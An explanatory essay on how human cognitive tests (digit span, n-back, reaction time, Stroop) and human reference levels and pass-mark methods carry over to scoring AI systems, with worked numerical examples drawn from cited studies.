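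The choice therefore depends on what the score is for. Combined tasks are fine for estimating how useful a system is, as long as the label names the combination. If a score is meant to measure a single ability, the evaluator should also report how well the system handles the task's other demands. For system A, "Induction: 63%" would be misleading, but readers would learn most of what they need to know from "63% on picture puzzles, with 70% of the pictures read correctly".

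## Do memory-span and speed tests mean the same thing for a machine?

Even a task with no irrelevant demands can measure something different in a machine than in a person. Memory-span and speed tests are informative about people because people can keep only a few things in mind at once and take a noticeable time to make even the simplest decision. A language model has different limits, so the same score may not be evidence of the same ability.

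### What the tests measure in people

Psychologists use several short tests to measure these human limits:

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Repeats digits that the tester reads out, either in the same order, backwards or sorted | Longest list without a mistake |
| n-back | Sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one n steps earlier | Share of correct answers |
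| Reaction time | Presses a button when a light comes on, or the right button for one of several lights | Time from light to press |
| Inspection time | Says which of two lines is longer after a very brief glimpse | Shortest glimpse that is enough |
| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a colour word | Extra time when word and ink disagree |

Digit span and n-back mainly test how much a person can keep in mind. In n-back, the person also has to keep updating the list. In 2-back, for example, someone who sees "k, a, k" should report a match at the third letter, then drop the first k and watch for another a.

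Reaction time and inspection time both measure speed, but a slow finger movement lengthens only reaction time, because in an inspection-time test people can take as long as they like to answer after the lines disappear. The Stroop task works because practised readers can't help reading the word. When "red" appears in blue ink, they have to hold back "red" before they can say "blue".

Psychologists care about these scores largely because they correlate with scores on reasoning tests. The correlation is fairly strong when people have to rearrange or update what they remember, and weaker for simple reaction time. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) points out that nearly every task produces intermediate results that have to stay available for later steps, which is a plausible reason for the correlation.

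### Digit span when the digits stay visible

A person who hears seven digits has to repeat them after the sound is gone. If an evaluator types the digits into a prompt instead, they stay in the context window while the model writes its answer, so the test is close to a test of copying.

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models text versions of the working memory subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Nine of the ten placed at or above the 99.5th percentile.

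The tenth model, Google's small Gemini Nano, repeated nine digits in the same order, which only 17.5% of people in that age group manage. It managed three digits backwards, and about 98% of people do at least that well. Only about 1% of people have such a large gap between their forward and backward spans. Nano also failed every item that required sorting a mixture of letters and numbers. The likely explanation is that it could copy text but could hardly rearrange it, so its forward span is a poor measure of working memory.

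The researchers acknowledge that models had an advantage on some of the converted tests because they could see the full context while answering. The conversion also put some models at a disadvantage because the instructions still contained phrases such as "Listen". Instead of repeating the digits, these models replied that they couldn't hear or that they were listening.

The human test also ends at nine digits forwards and eight backwards, so it can't distinguish a model that can handle nine digits from one that can handle a thousand. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, therefore wrote versions with 2 to 1,600 items. Each of their four subtests has 18 questions with four answer options, and the wrong options differ from the right one only in small details, such as two swapped digits. These are the results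 for Google's older Gemini models:

| Model | Same order | Reversed | Numbers sorted | Numbers and letters sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67% | 39% | 61% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72% | 56% | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 67% | 72% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro scored 100% on all four, so even these much longer tests no longer distinguish between the newer models. The lower scores are imprecise because each subtest has few questions. The confidence interval for 1.5 Flash on reversed digits runs from 17% to 61%, which includes the 25% it would get by guessing.

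In this test, the sequence and all four options are in the prompt. A person with the same page on paper could compare them digit by digit while remembering only a few digits at a time. Checking 1,600 digits would be very tedious but wouldn't take an extraordinary memory. The researchers write that the longest sequences are far beyond human working memory, which is true of a list someone hears once. But Burnell and colleagues' rule is that people and systems take a test under the same conditions, so the human sample would get the printed page too, and many people would probably do well.

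A score of 100% is still useful to someone who wants a model to check long account numbers, because they need to know whether it confuses similar strings. But "exact matching" would be a clearer name for this ability, because readers who see "working memory" will assume the score means what it would mean for a person.

In particular, they may expect a high score to go with good reasoning. In the 2024 study by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest working memory score in the group, 150 on a scale where the average person gets 100. Its score for perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, was 50. Only about 0.1% of people have a gap that large. The perceptual tests require vision, so the gap is only weak evidence that the model reasoned badly. But a psychologist who inferred this model's other abilities from its memory span, as psychologists usually do with people, would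 have been badly wrong.

### Did the model understand the n-back task?

N-back looks harder to pass by copying, because the answer depends on tracking positions. In an earlier study, Gong and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that its performance fell sharply from 1-back to 3-back. They concluded that the model had a working memory limit of about three items, apparently similar to people's.

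Hu and Lewis suspected that poor scores might come from misunderstanding the instructions. They tested GPT-3.5 and seven models with public weights on 50 sequences of 24 letters. In each sequence, 8 letters matched the one n steps earlier. The models first saw a worked example, then received one letter at a time. Each time, they had to name the letter n steps back before saying whether the two were identical. The table gives the share of times they named the right letter:

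| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100% | 14% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Four of the eight models did slightly better on 3-back than on 2-back. If they were simply limited in how many letters they can hold, we would expect them to do worse on 3-back.

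Asking for the letter also showed the researchers which mistake a model was making. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B almost always named the letter one step back, which is the correct answer in the 1-back task. If a person did this, the experimenter would explain the task again. The researchers tried that with the model, using short practice sequences and feedback after every answer, but after ten attempts it still hadn't given two correct answers in a row.

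Gemma 2 27B failed differently. It began the 2-back task correctly, but by about halfway through a sequence it was giving 1-back answers more often than 2-back ones. To find out why, the researchers filled the start of its conversation with 1-back answers. The more they added, the more the model kept giving 1-back answers, despite the instructions and the worked example. Adding correct answers had a much weaker effect. This is a kind of interference, in which earlier text leads the model to follow the wrong rule. In an average score it can look like forgetting, even though the letters and the instructions are still in the context window.

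The researchers tested the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, up to 10-back, where it still named the right letter 57% of the time. This rose to 72% when they first gave it worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back. Better teaching shouldn't increase a fixed memory capacity by that much, so part of the difficulty was in understanding or following the task. The rest may be a real limit, but it could as easily be a limit on finding the right position in a text as a limit on memory.

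How an evaluator scores n-back also matters. In the 10-back condition without the extra examples, Llama's "identical" and "different" answers were right 72% of the time. A system that always said "different" would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the letters didn't match. The share of letters named correctly is much more informative.

Hendrycks and colleagues give one point for a score of at least 85% on dual 2-back, in which the system monitors images and sounds together. The models in the experiment are all old, and a current system that can process both streams would probably understand the instructions. If a system fails, however, the evaluator can easily check whether its errors are the ones it would make if it were doing 1-back instead. If they are, the zero is evidence that the system misunderstood the task, and little evidence about its capacity.

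### Remembering what nobody has written down

A closer equivalent of human working memory would be information that a model has to keep without writing it down. Hu and Lewis give the example of completing the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine was". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can get to Yoko Ono, and if her name must come next, it has to do both in a single pass through its network. According to Hu and Lewis, Biran and colleagues found that early layers of the network identify the singer, but later layers often fail to get from him to his spouse.

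This task needs knowledge as well as memory, so an evaluator should also ask separately who performed the song and whom he married. If the model answers both correctly but can't complete the sentence, it is failing to combine the two facts. If the model can write "John Lennon" first, it can read that intermediate result from its own text, which largely removes the memory demand.

An evaluator could also ask a system to choose a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, then ask in separate copies of the same conversation whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. A system that has settled on a number should say yes in exactly one copy. If it writes private notes before answering, it could pass by putting the number there, and the test would again measure reading of visible text. The evaluator would need to know whether the system can still see those notes in the next turn.

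Tests like these seem to give better evidence of an internal store than tests that put a list in the prompt. But failing them may not matter much to users, because a system that can write everything down may rarely need such a store. Burnell and colleagues measure only how well a system keeps track of information, which avoids arguing about whether a context window is working memory. An evaluator still has to say whether the system could see the text during the test.

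### Ten points for speed

In the AGI Score, speed is worth as much as mathematics. It consists of ten tasks worth one point each:

| Task | Example | Point for GPT-4 and GPT-5? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual search | Find every "a" and "t" in a passage | No |
| Perceptual comparison | Find the names that differ between two lists | No |
| Reading | Read a passage for 60 seconds, then answer a question | Yes |
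| Writing | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | Yes |
| Number facility | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | Yes |
| Simple reaction | Say "hello" immediately | No |
| Choice reaction | Answer L or R depending on the direction of an arrow | No |
| Inspection time | Find the character that differs between two strings | No |
| Comparison speed | Say whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger | No |
| Pointer fluency | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds | No |

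A system earns each point by matching or beating the average well-educated adult on the same task. Time spent "thinking" counts, so a model that spends a minute comparing 5.11 and 5.9 is slow even if it then writes the answer instantly. The task descriptions don't give the adults' average times, so an evaluator has to find or measure them.

Hendrycks and colleagues say GPT-4 missed these points because it lacked the necessary abilities with images and sound, while GPT-5 had those abilities but was slow. That makes sense for pointing a mouse or reacting to a flash in a video. It is less obvious why it would apply to comparing 5.11 and 5.9, which needs only text. The paper reports no times for either model.

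Both Wechsler studies left out the speed tests. In 2024 the researchers saw no clear way to keep the procedure close enough to the original for a valid comparison with human norms. In the Coding subtest, for example, a person copies symbols by hand as quickly as possible.

Converting an inspection time test for a machine can change what it measures. In the human test, people see two lines briefly but can take their time answering. Hendrycks and colleagues instead give the system two strings that differ in one character and measure how quickly it answers. Because a prompt doesn't vanish after a tenth of a second, the text version is another reaction time test. An evaluator could flash the two lines in a video, but a system that takes in only one frame per second would miss an 80-millisecond flash 92% of the time. The result would then depend almost entirely on the frame rate, rather than on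 how quickly the system can tell the lines apart.

### What a system's response time consists of

The time between sending a prompt and getting an answer is the latency. Throughput is how much text a system processes per second. For a language model, a rough formula for latency is

latency = waiting time + (tokens read / reading rate) + (tokens written / writing rate)

where the tokens written include any thinking before the answer. Suppose the waiting time is 0.5 seconds, the model reads 5,000 tokens per second, and it writes 50 (all three numbers are invented). Saying "hello" takes about 0.52 seconds. If the model first writes 500 tokens of thinking, it takes about 10.5 seconds.

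Much of the measured speed has little to do with the model itself. Faster chips raise both rates. A busy server may make a request wait, or process many requests together, which increases total throughput but can slow each answer. A long network connection adds delay. The reasoning setting, which controls how long the model thinks, can affect speed more than all of these. Two evaluators who test the same model on different days, from different places or with different settings can easily get different speeds.

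The comparison with people also depends on when the clock starts. The task is to read "After reading this, immediately say 'hello'" and then say "hello". At 240 words a minute, an adult takes 1.5 seconds just to read those six words, so the model's 0.52 seconds is much faster if the clock starts when the instruction appears. If the person's clock starts when they finish reading, the model may be slower, since a person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light.

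### Reading five hours of text in twenty seconds

For reading speed, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring how long a system takes to produce its first token after receiving a prompt of 100,000 tokens. In English, that is about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need

75,000 / 240 = 312.5 minutes, or about five hours and 12 minutes

With the invented rates above, the model would start answering after 20.5 seconds, about 900 times as fast as the adult. A system that took an hour would still be five times as fast. Nearly any system that accepts a prompt of this length will therefore pass, so the point doesn't separate fast systems from slow ones.

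The measurement also leaves out comprehension. Hendrycks and colleagues define reading speed as the rate of reading "with full comprehension", but a system can produce a first token without understanding anything. Their other example tests comprehension by asking what "feelies" are after a passage that mentions them. An evaluator could do the same with the long prompt by asking several questions about different parts of it and counting the time only if the answers are right.

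If the test is repeated with the same passage, the second run may be much faster, because some services store the results of processing a prompt and can then skip most of the reading. Using a new passage for every run avoids this. The evaluator should also decide whether the first token of hidden thinking stops the clock. Under the rule that thinking time counts, it would be more consistent to wait for the first token of the actual answer.

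### Passing the Stroop test without the conflict

Speed also matters for the AGI Score's naming facility point, which involves the slideshow of objects and a 90-millisecond limit on the Stroop effect. Even a system that needs several seconds per word can meet the Stroop limit.

A person who takes 700 milliseconds per word when word and ink match, and 820 when they don't, is much faster but fails because the effect is 120 milliseconds. Naming facility is about how long naming takes, and subtracting one time from the other removes that information.

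A person may show a small Stroop effect because they are good at holding back the word, or because they can't read it and so have nothing to hold back. A machine also faces no conflict if it receives the colour as a separate piece of text or gets it from image software that ignores the letters. Even if the letters influence its answer, they may cause more errors without any extra delay, since a model usually takes about as long to write "red" as "blue". A system that thinks before answering could take longer on conflicting words, but an evaluator would have to check whether this happens.

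Random delays make the criterion worse. Say a system has no Stroop effect, but its response times vary with a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds because of the network and the server. With 20 matching and 20 conflicting words, the standard error of the difference is

300 × √(2/20) ≈ 95 milliseconds

The system would then fail by chance about 17% of the time. With 200 words of each kind, the standard error falls to 30 milliseconds, and the system would almost never fail. More trials would make the result reliable, but it would still be poor evidence of naming facility.

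The slideshow is a much better test. An evaluator could count how many objects a system names correctly per minute and compare that with the adult rate. A separate Stroop test could still help measure resistance to distraction, provided it counts errors and the evaluator first confirms that the system reads the words.

### Should speed count as an ability?

The best argument for rating speed is that being slow limits what a system can do. An interpreter who translates every sentence perfectly but needs two minutes for each can't follow a conversation. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters and give the example of a self-driving car that must spot a hazard in time. They also accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a system with a good strategy solves a problem sooner. But they leave speed off their list of faculties because it also depends on hardware and network speed.

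That objection is weaker than it looks, because a person's reaction time also depends on physical factors, such as how quickly nerves carry signals, and psychologists don't subtract these. If the aim is to rate a whole working system, its chips are arguably as much a part of it as nerves are of a person.

Unlike a person, an AI system can be made faster with better hardware. If better chips and connections somehow gave GPT-5 the seven speed points it lacks, its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 64% without any change in what the model knows or how it reasons. It could lose those points again if the company running it gave each user less computing power. A speed rating therefore applies to a particular service at a particular time, and evaluators should report it with the date, the reasoning setting and whatever they know about the hardware.

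A separate speed rating also hides the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A system might solve 60% of a set of problems in two seconds each without thinking, and 90% in 40 seconds each with thinking. An evaluator who turns thinking on for the mathematics tests and off for the speed tests would credit the system with both the higher accuracy and the faster speed, which it can't achieve together. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, in which the product sets the thinking time automatically. Using one mode throughout reduces this problem, but the table still doesn't show how long each correct answer took.

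Burnell and colleagues propose measuring speed alongside every faculty, which would fill this gap and seems the better choice for comparing models. The evaluator would report both results for the imagined system, 60% at two seconds and 90% at 40 seconds. A user who needs a live interpreter could then look at the first figure, and one who can wait for a proof could look at the second.

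## Whose performance counts as the human level?

A system must match the average well-educated adult to earn a speed point in the AGI Score. To set a human reference level like this one, an evaluator picks a group of people, such as all adults or university graduates, and a point in that group's range of scores, such as the median (the score that half the group exceeds) or the 90th percentile. The phrase "human level" leaves both choices open. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", points out that a popular definition of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, doesn't specify which people.

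### The same score against different groups

Suppose that all adults average 100 points on a reasoning test, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Graduates average half a standard deviation more, 107.5, and people who solve logic problems for a living average 122.5. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, these are the percentiles for three possible scores:

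| Score | Among all adults | Among graduates | Among professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50th | 31st | 7th |
| 107.5 | 69th | 50th | 16th |
| 122.5 | 93rd | 84th | 50th |

A system that scores 100 is at the median of all adults but only at the 31st percentile of graduates. Its developer could correctly say that it matches a typical adult, even though 69% of graduates score higher.

If an evaluator publishes the full range of scores for both groups, readers can convert one reference level into the other, but not if the evaluator reports only that a system is "above the human average". The conversion also differs between abilities. Graduates probably outperform other adults by more in algebra than in reaction time, so switching from all adults to graduates would lower a system's algebra percentile more. A profile of ten percentiles can so change shape when the reference group changes,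 even if the system's answers stay the same.

### Adults who have the skill

Morris and colleagues compare a system with "skilled adults", meaning adults who possess the skill in question. For writing in English, these are people who are literate and fluent in English. Their levels are:

| Level | Performance on a task |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
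| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Restricting the comparison group to people who have the skill prevents a system from looking good just because most people never learned it. If one adult in ten knows calculus and the rest score zero, a system that beats 40% of those who know it also beats 94% of all adults, but Morris and colleagues would still not call it Competent.

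Deciding who has the skill is difficult. Someone who took one calculus course 20 years ago might or might not count, and including many such people would make the 50th percentile much easier to reach. Almost every adult has some attention and memory, so for those abilities "skilled adults" would mean nearly all adults.

The reference group can easily shift, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. They place DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, at the Expert level because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But their definition of Expert requires it to beat 90% of the people who can draw well, and most people can't. The researchers call their placement of example systems approximate, and they don't propose a benchmark that would settle such cases.

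To be a "Competent AGI", a system must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The group of skilled adults changes with the task, so the system might have to write like a median writer, program like a median programmer and translate like a median translator. Very few people could do all three, so the standard is higher than the word "median" suggests.

### Experts

Some evaluators use experts as the reference group. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, used 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

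Taking the best attempt makes the reference level depend on how many people try. The better of two randomly chosen experts will on average be at the 67th percentile of such experts, and the best of five will be at the 83rd. Different people may also be best at different tasks, so a system could fall short of the baseline of best attempts and still do better overall than every individual expert.

An expert baseline makes sense when the system might do an expert's work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts average about 70% in their own fields, while the leading models scored 85–88%. That comparison is useful to someone choosing between a model's answer and a chemist's. Expert baselines are less useful for rating general abilities such as attention or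 working memory, which have no obvious profession to recruit from.

### Adults who finished school

Burnell and colleagues limit their sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). They do this because real-world tasks often need knowledge and abilities that people fully develop only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education. Their public announcement leaves out the education condition and mentions only a demographically representative sample of adults.

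In the United States, counting only adults who finished high school makes little difference. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) gives census figures for 2022, when 9% of adults aged 25 and over had not finished high school. Even if they all had the lowest test scores, leaving them out would raise the median only to the 54.5th percentile of all adults (9 + 91/2). In a country where half of adults had not finished school, the median could rise to the 75th percentile. The proposal doesn't name a country, so one still has to be chosen. Requiring a bachelor's degree would change the group much more, since only 37% of those American adults had one.

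The evaluator also has to decide how many people to test. If a system's true position is at percentile p (written as a fraction) and the evaluator tests n people, the standard error of the measured percentile is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a system at the median and a sample of 200 people, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentile points. The measured percentile would fall between the 43rd and the 57th about 95% of the time. Halving the error would take a sample of 800 people. The formula covers only random sampling error.

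This matters because Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median on even one faculty as a sign of significant weakness. Suppose a system's true level is the 53rd percentile on all ten faculties. With a sample of 200 people, it has about a 20% chance of scoring below the sample median on any given faculty. If the ten errors were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 89%. Because the same people would take all the tests, the errors would be partly correlated and the chance would be lower, but probably still too high to ignore.

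The researchers' other landmark is the 99th percentile. They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, which would be somewhat stricter, but decided that the uncertainty around a maximum is too hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise with sample size, so testing more people would make the requirement harder. The best of 200 people is typically at about the 99.5th percentile of the population, and the best of 10,000 at about the 99.99th.

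A sample of 200 people is too small to measure the 99th percentile well. On average, only two of them would be above it. In 13% of such samples nobody would be, so a system at the 99th percentile would appear to beat everyone.

A profile also gives different information from a single percentile. If people's scores on any two of the ten faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A system slightly above the median on every faculty is therefore average on each one, but its profile is unusually even by human standards. If a system were at the 99th percentile on all ten, as many as one person in ten could still outscore it on at least one faculty, provided a different 1% of people were ahead on each.

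### Everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues would base the human level on the whole world population. They object that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They say reviews of human baselines have found small samples, missing uncertainty estimates, and tests that gave people and models different questions.

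Nobody can test a random sample of humanity, so the researchers start with existing results, including those from PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in many countries; TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science; and a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank study. For each question, they give a language model the text, a description of the people who took the test, and the share who answered correctly. The model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer correctly, taking into account factors such as age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

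To check the method, the researchers gave language models the results for a subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to estimate the results for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results.

It worked much less well on TIMSS, where the average error was 12 to 16 points. The estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so on that measure the researchers would have done better without the language model. They present this as a gap that better models could close, which is possible. But TIMSS is the more relevant of the two tests because it compares people from different countries, and the researchers found that errors grow with cultural distance.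 Even a perfect result on this check would only show that a model can estimate the results of people who took a test, and most of the world's population has never taken one.

The estimates raise a doubt about the demand levels of Zhou and colleagues, whose rule of thumb is that each higher level cuts the share of people who succeed tenfold. (Zhou is also an author of this paper.) The estimates suggest a factor of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension, where questions at higher levels were hardly any harder for people. If that is right, level 4 in attention and level 4 in comprehension are very different human reference levels. However, these factors come from language models' estimates and need checking against people's actual results.

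### Who is the well-educated adult?

In their appendices, Hendrycks and colleagues turn their "well-educated adult" into several different reference levels:

| Part of the AGI Score | Reference level |
|---|---|
| Speed | The average well-educated adult |
| Fluency | The typical well-educated adult |
| Science, social science and history | The top score, 5, on Advanced Placement (AP) exams |
| Induction | The 50th and 90th percentiles of "a human population" |
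| Writing | 4 out of 6 on GRE essays |
| Deduction, theory of mind, speech recognition | Scores on particular datasets that the paper calls "human-level" |

"Average" and "typical" may be meant as synonyms, but they can give different results if "average" is read as the mean and "typical" as the median. Suppose five adults have reaction times of 0.2, 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 1 second. Their mean is 0.4 seconds and their median is 0.25, so a system that takes 0.35 seconds is faster than the average adult but slower than the typical one.

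The AP standard is much higher. According to the paper, a 5 often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among people who take the exam, who are mostly pupils who have just studied the subject. Plenty of well-educated adults couldn't get a 5 in chemistry 20 years after leaving school. The scheme makes this easier by letting a system earn full points with its best two of three sciences, two of five social sciences and two of four kinds of history, but a person would still need top scores in six subjects.

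The paper doesn't specify which population its induction standard is based on, so the standard could be lower or higher than it looks. If it is based on all adults, and graduates have the half-standard-deviation lead from the earlier example, a system could start earning points at the graduates' 31st percentile. If it is based on graduates, the system would have to reach the 69th percentile of all adults to earn the same points.

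In mathematics, full points require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not the combined skills of all such people. But probably few graduates could pass every part of the test. The researchers partly concede this in their limitations section, where they say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a college degree.

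A real graduate would probably score below 100% too, so GPT-5, at 57%, was probably less than 43 points behind a well-educated adult. If graduates averaged 80%, for example, the gap would have been 23 points. The paper gives no AGI Scores for people. Giving all the tasks to a few dozen graduates would be a lot of work, especially the memory tests with their long delays, but it would show how demanding the standard is and which parts most graduates fail.

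### Four tests with a "human-level" mark

For four datasets, the paper gives a specific human score that a system has to reach:

| Dataset | What it tests | "Human-level" mark |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deduction | 86% correct |
| FANToM | Theory of mind | 87.5% correct |
| ToMBench | Theory of mind | 85.4% correct |
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings | Speech recognition | Under 5.83% word errors |
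| LibriSpeech, harder recordings | Speech recognition | Under 12.69% word errors |

(The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. The two marks allow about one error in 17 words and one in eight.)

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a paper for each dataset, but they don't say whose performance set the human level, how many people took part, or under what conditions. They also don't claim that these people were well-educated adults. "Human-level" could mean the average, median or best result of students, online workers or specialists.

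The human level could also refer to a group's combined answer. If three people each answer 85% of two-option questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. The human level for the same three people could therefore be 85% or 94%. For speech, the level also depends on whether the listeners could replay a recording or had to write down what they heard the first time.

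These marks may be less precise than their decimals suggest. If the 85.4% came from 100 independent answers, its standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, and a system's score of 83% would not be clearly different from the human score. With 10,000 answers, the standard error would be about 0.35 points, and the difference would be clear.

People can also lose points because they disagree with the answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) compared people's judgments with the single "correct" answers in several common AI benchmarks and found high levels of disagreement. One question asked whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive, which sensible people could answer either way. On a test with many such questions, a human score of 85% would partly measure how often people share the test writer's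 opinion. A system could beat that score by learning the test writer's habits, without understanding people any better than the participants do.

The same paper criticizes a surprising number of tests for claiming to measure human-like performance without any human data. A "human-level" mark with a source is at least an improvement on that, but readers need more than a citation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment.

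Most of this would fit in a line or two beside each mark in the AGI Score.

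## Where is the pass mark set, and how is credit given?

Even a well-documented human score doesn't determine where the pass mark should be. If adults average 85% on a logic test, an evaluator could require 85%, or 75% because many competent adults score below average, or 95% because they want a reliable system. In *Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) cite Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a passing score, which is the number on the test that represents it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult as their standard. The people who run school and licensing exams have formal procedures for turning a standard into a passing score.

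### The Angoff method

In the Angoff method, which takes its name from William Angoff, a panel of judges imagines people who are only just good enough to pass. For each question, each judge estimates what share of these borderline people would answer correctly. A judge's estimates add up to the score that the judge expects from a borderline person, and the average of these sums is the pass mark. Here is an invented example with four questions:

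| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The three sums average 2.6, so the pass mark is 65%. Panels often work in several rounds. After the first, the judges see each other's estimates, and sometimes the results of real test-takers, and then estimate again. Plake and Cizek (2012), in *Variations on a Theme*, say this method is probably still the most popular overall, although schools now use it less.

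The estimates are hard to make. Cizek and colleagues describe a study in which even teachers who knew both the test and the pupils weren't very accurate at predicting how many borderline pupils would get a question right. In another version, judges only say yes or no to whether a borderline person would answer each question correctly, and the pass mark is the number of yeses. Judges find this easier, but it can distort the result. If a borderline person has a 70% chance of getting each question right, a judge should say yes every time, and the pass mark becomes 100%. With a 40% chance, it becomes zero.

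### The bookmark method

The bookmark method has partly replaced Angoff's in schools. The organisers give the test to many people, then print the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through it and places a bookmark where a borderline person's chance of answering correctly drops below 67%. A statistical model then converts the bookmark's position into a level of ability, and that level into a score.

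In the simplest model, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues use for AI systems. The probability of a correct answer is 67% when ability exceeds difficulty by about 0.71, so the organisers add 0.71 to the difficulty of the question at the bookmark. They average the results across judges and calculate the score a person of that ability would get on the whole test.

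Cizek and colleagues work through the example of a 50-point reading test for 11-year-olds in Britain, with a panel of 12 judges. No judge went past the sixth page of the booklet, but the pass mark was about 15 points, because a child with a 67% chance of getting the sixth item right also has some chance of getting each of the harder items right.

Some researchers prefer 50% to 67% with this model. At 50%, the organisers add nothing to the difficulty, so the same bookmarks produce a lower pass mark.

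Judges can also sort whole pieces of work, which suits essays and other long answers. In another of the module's examples, 20 judges sort 40 completed language tests into four levels without knowing the scores. The mark between the lowest two levels is about 20 out of 50, the score at which judges become more likely to choose the higher level than the lower.

### How much do panels disagree?

*Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, a study of the Korean Medical Licensing Examination, followed a panel through five rounds of yes/no judgments. The pass mark fell from 217 of 320 questions (67.8%) in the first round to 198 (61.9%) in the fifth. The panel also used the Hofstee method, in which judges state the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. This method gave a pass mark of 204 questions (63.8%). In *Possibility of using the yes/no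 Angoff method as a substitute*, a study of the same exam, a panel's acceptable pass marks ranged from 56.25% to 69.5%.

The Korean judges' growing agreement from round to round doesn't show that their pass mark became more accurate. *Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) simulated 4,900 panels with a known "true" pass mark to measure each panel's error. Disagreement among a panel's judges explained only about 5% of the differences in error between panels. A second round in which judges learned only each other's opinions made practically no difference. The simulation left out test results, which real panels often see as well.

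The usual advice is to use 5 to 30 judges. Shulruf and colleagues found that about 15 are enough unless the test is short. But they cite an earlier estimate that it takes at least 87 randomly chosen judges to be 95% sure that the error is at most one question.

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true pass mark, and there may not be one. Cizek and colleagues say that judges translate a policy decision into a number, and that two methods can give different numbers without either being wrong. Agreement between them shows that the result is precise, but not that it is accurate. The professional testing standards they quote therefore emphasise disclosure. Test developers should document how and why they chose a mark, report the measurement error near it, and estimate what percentage of people would get the same result if they took the test twice.

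### Where do the marks in the AGI Score come from?

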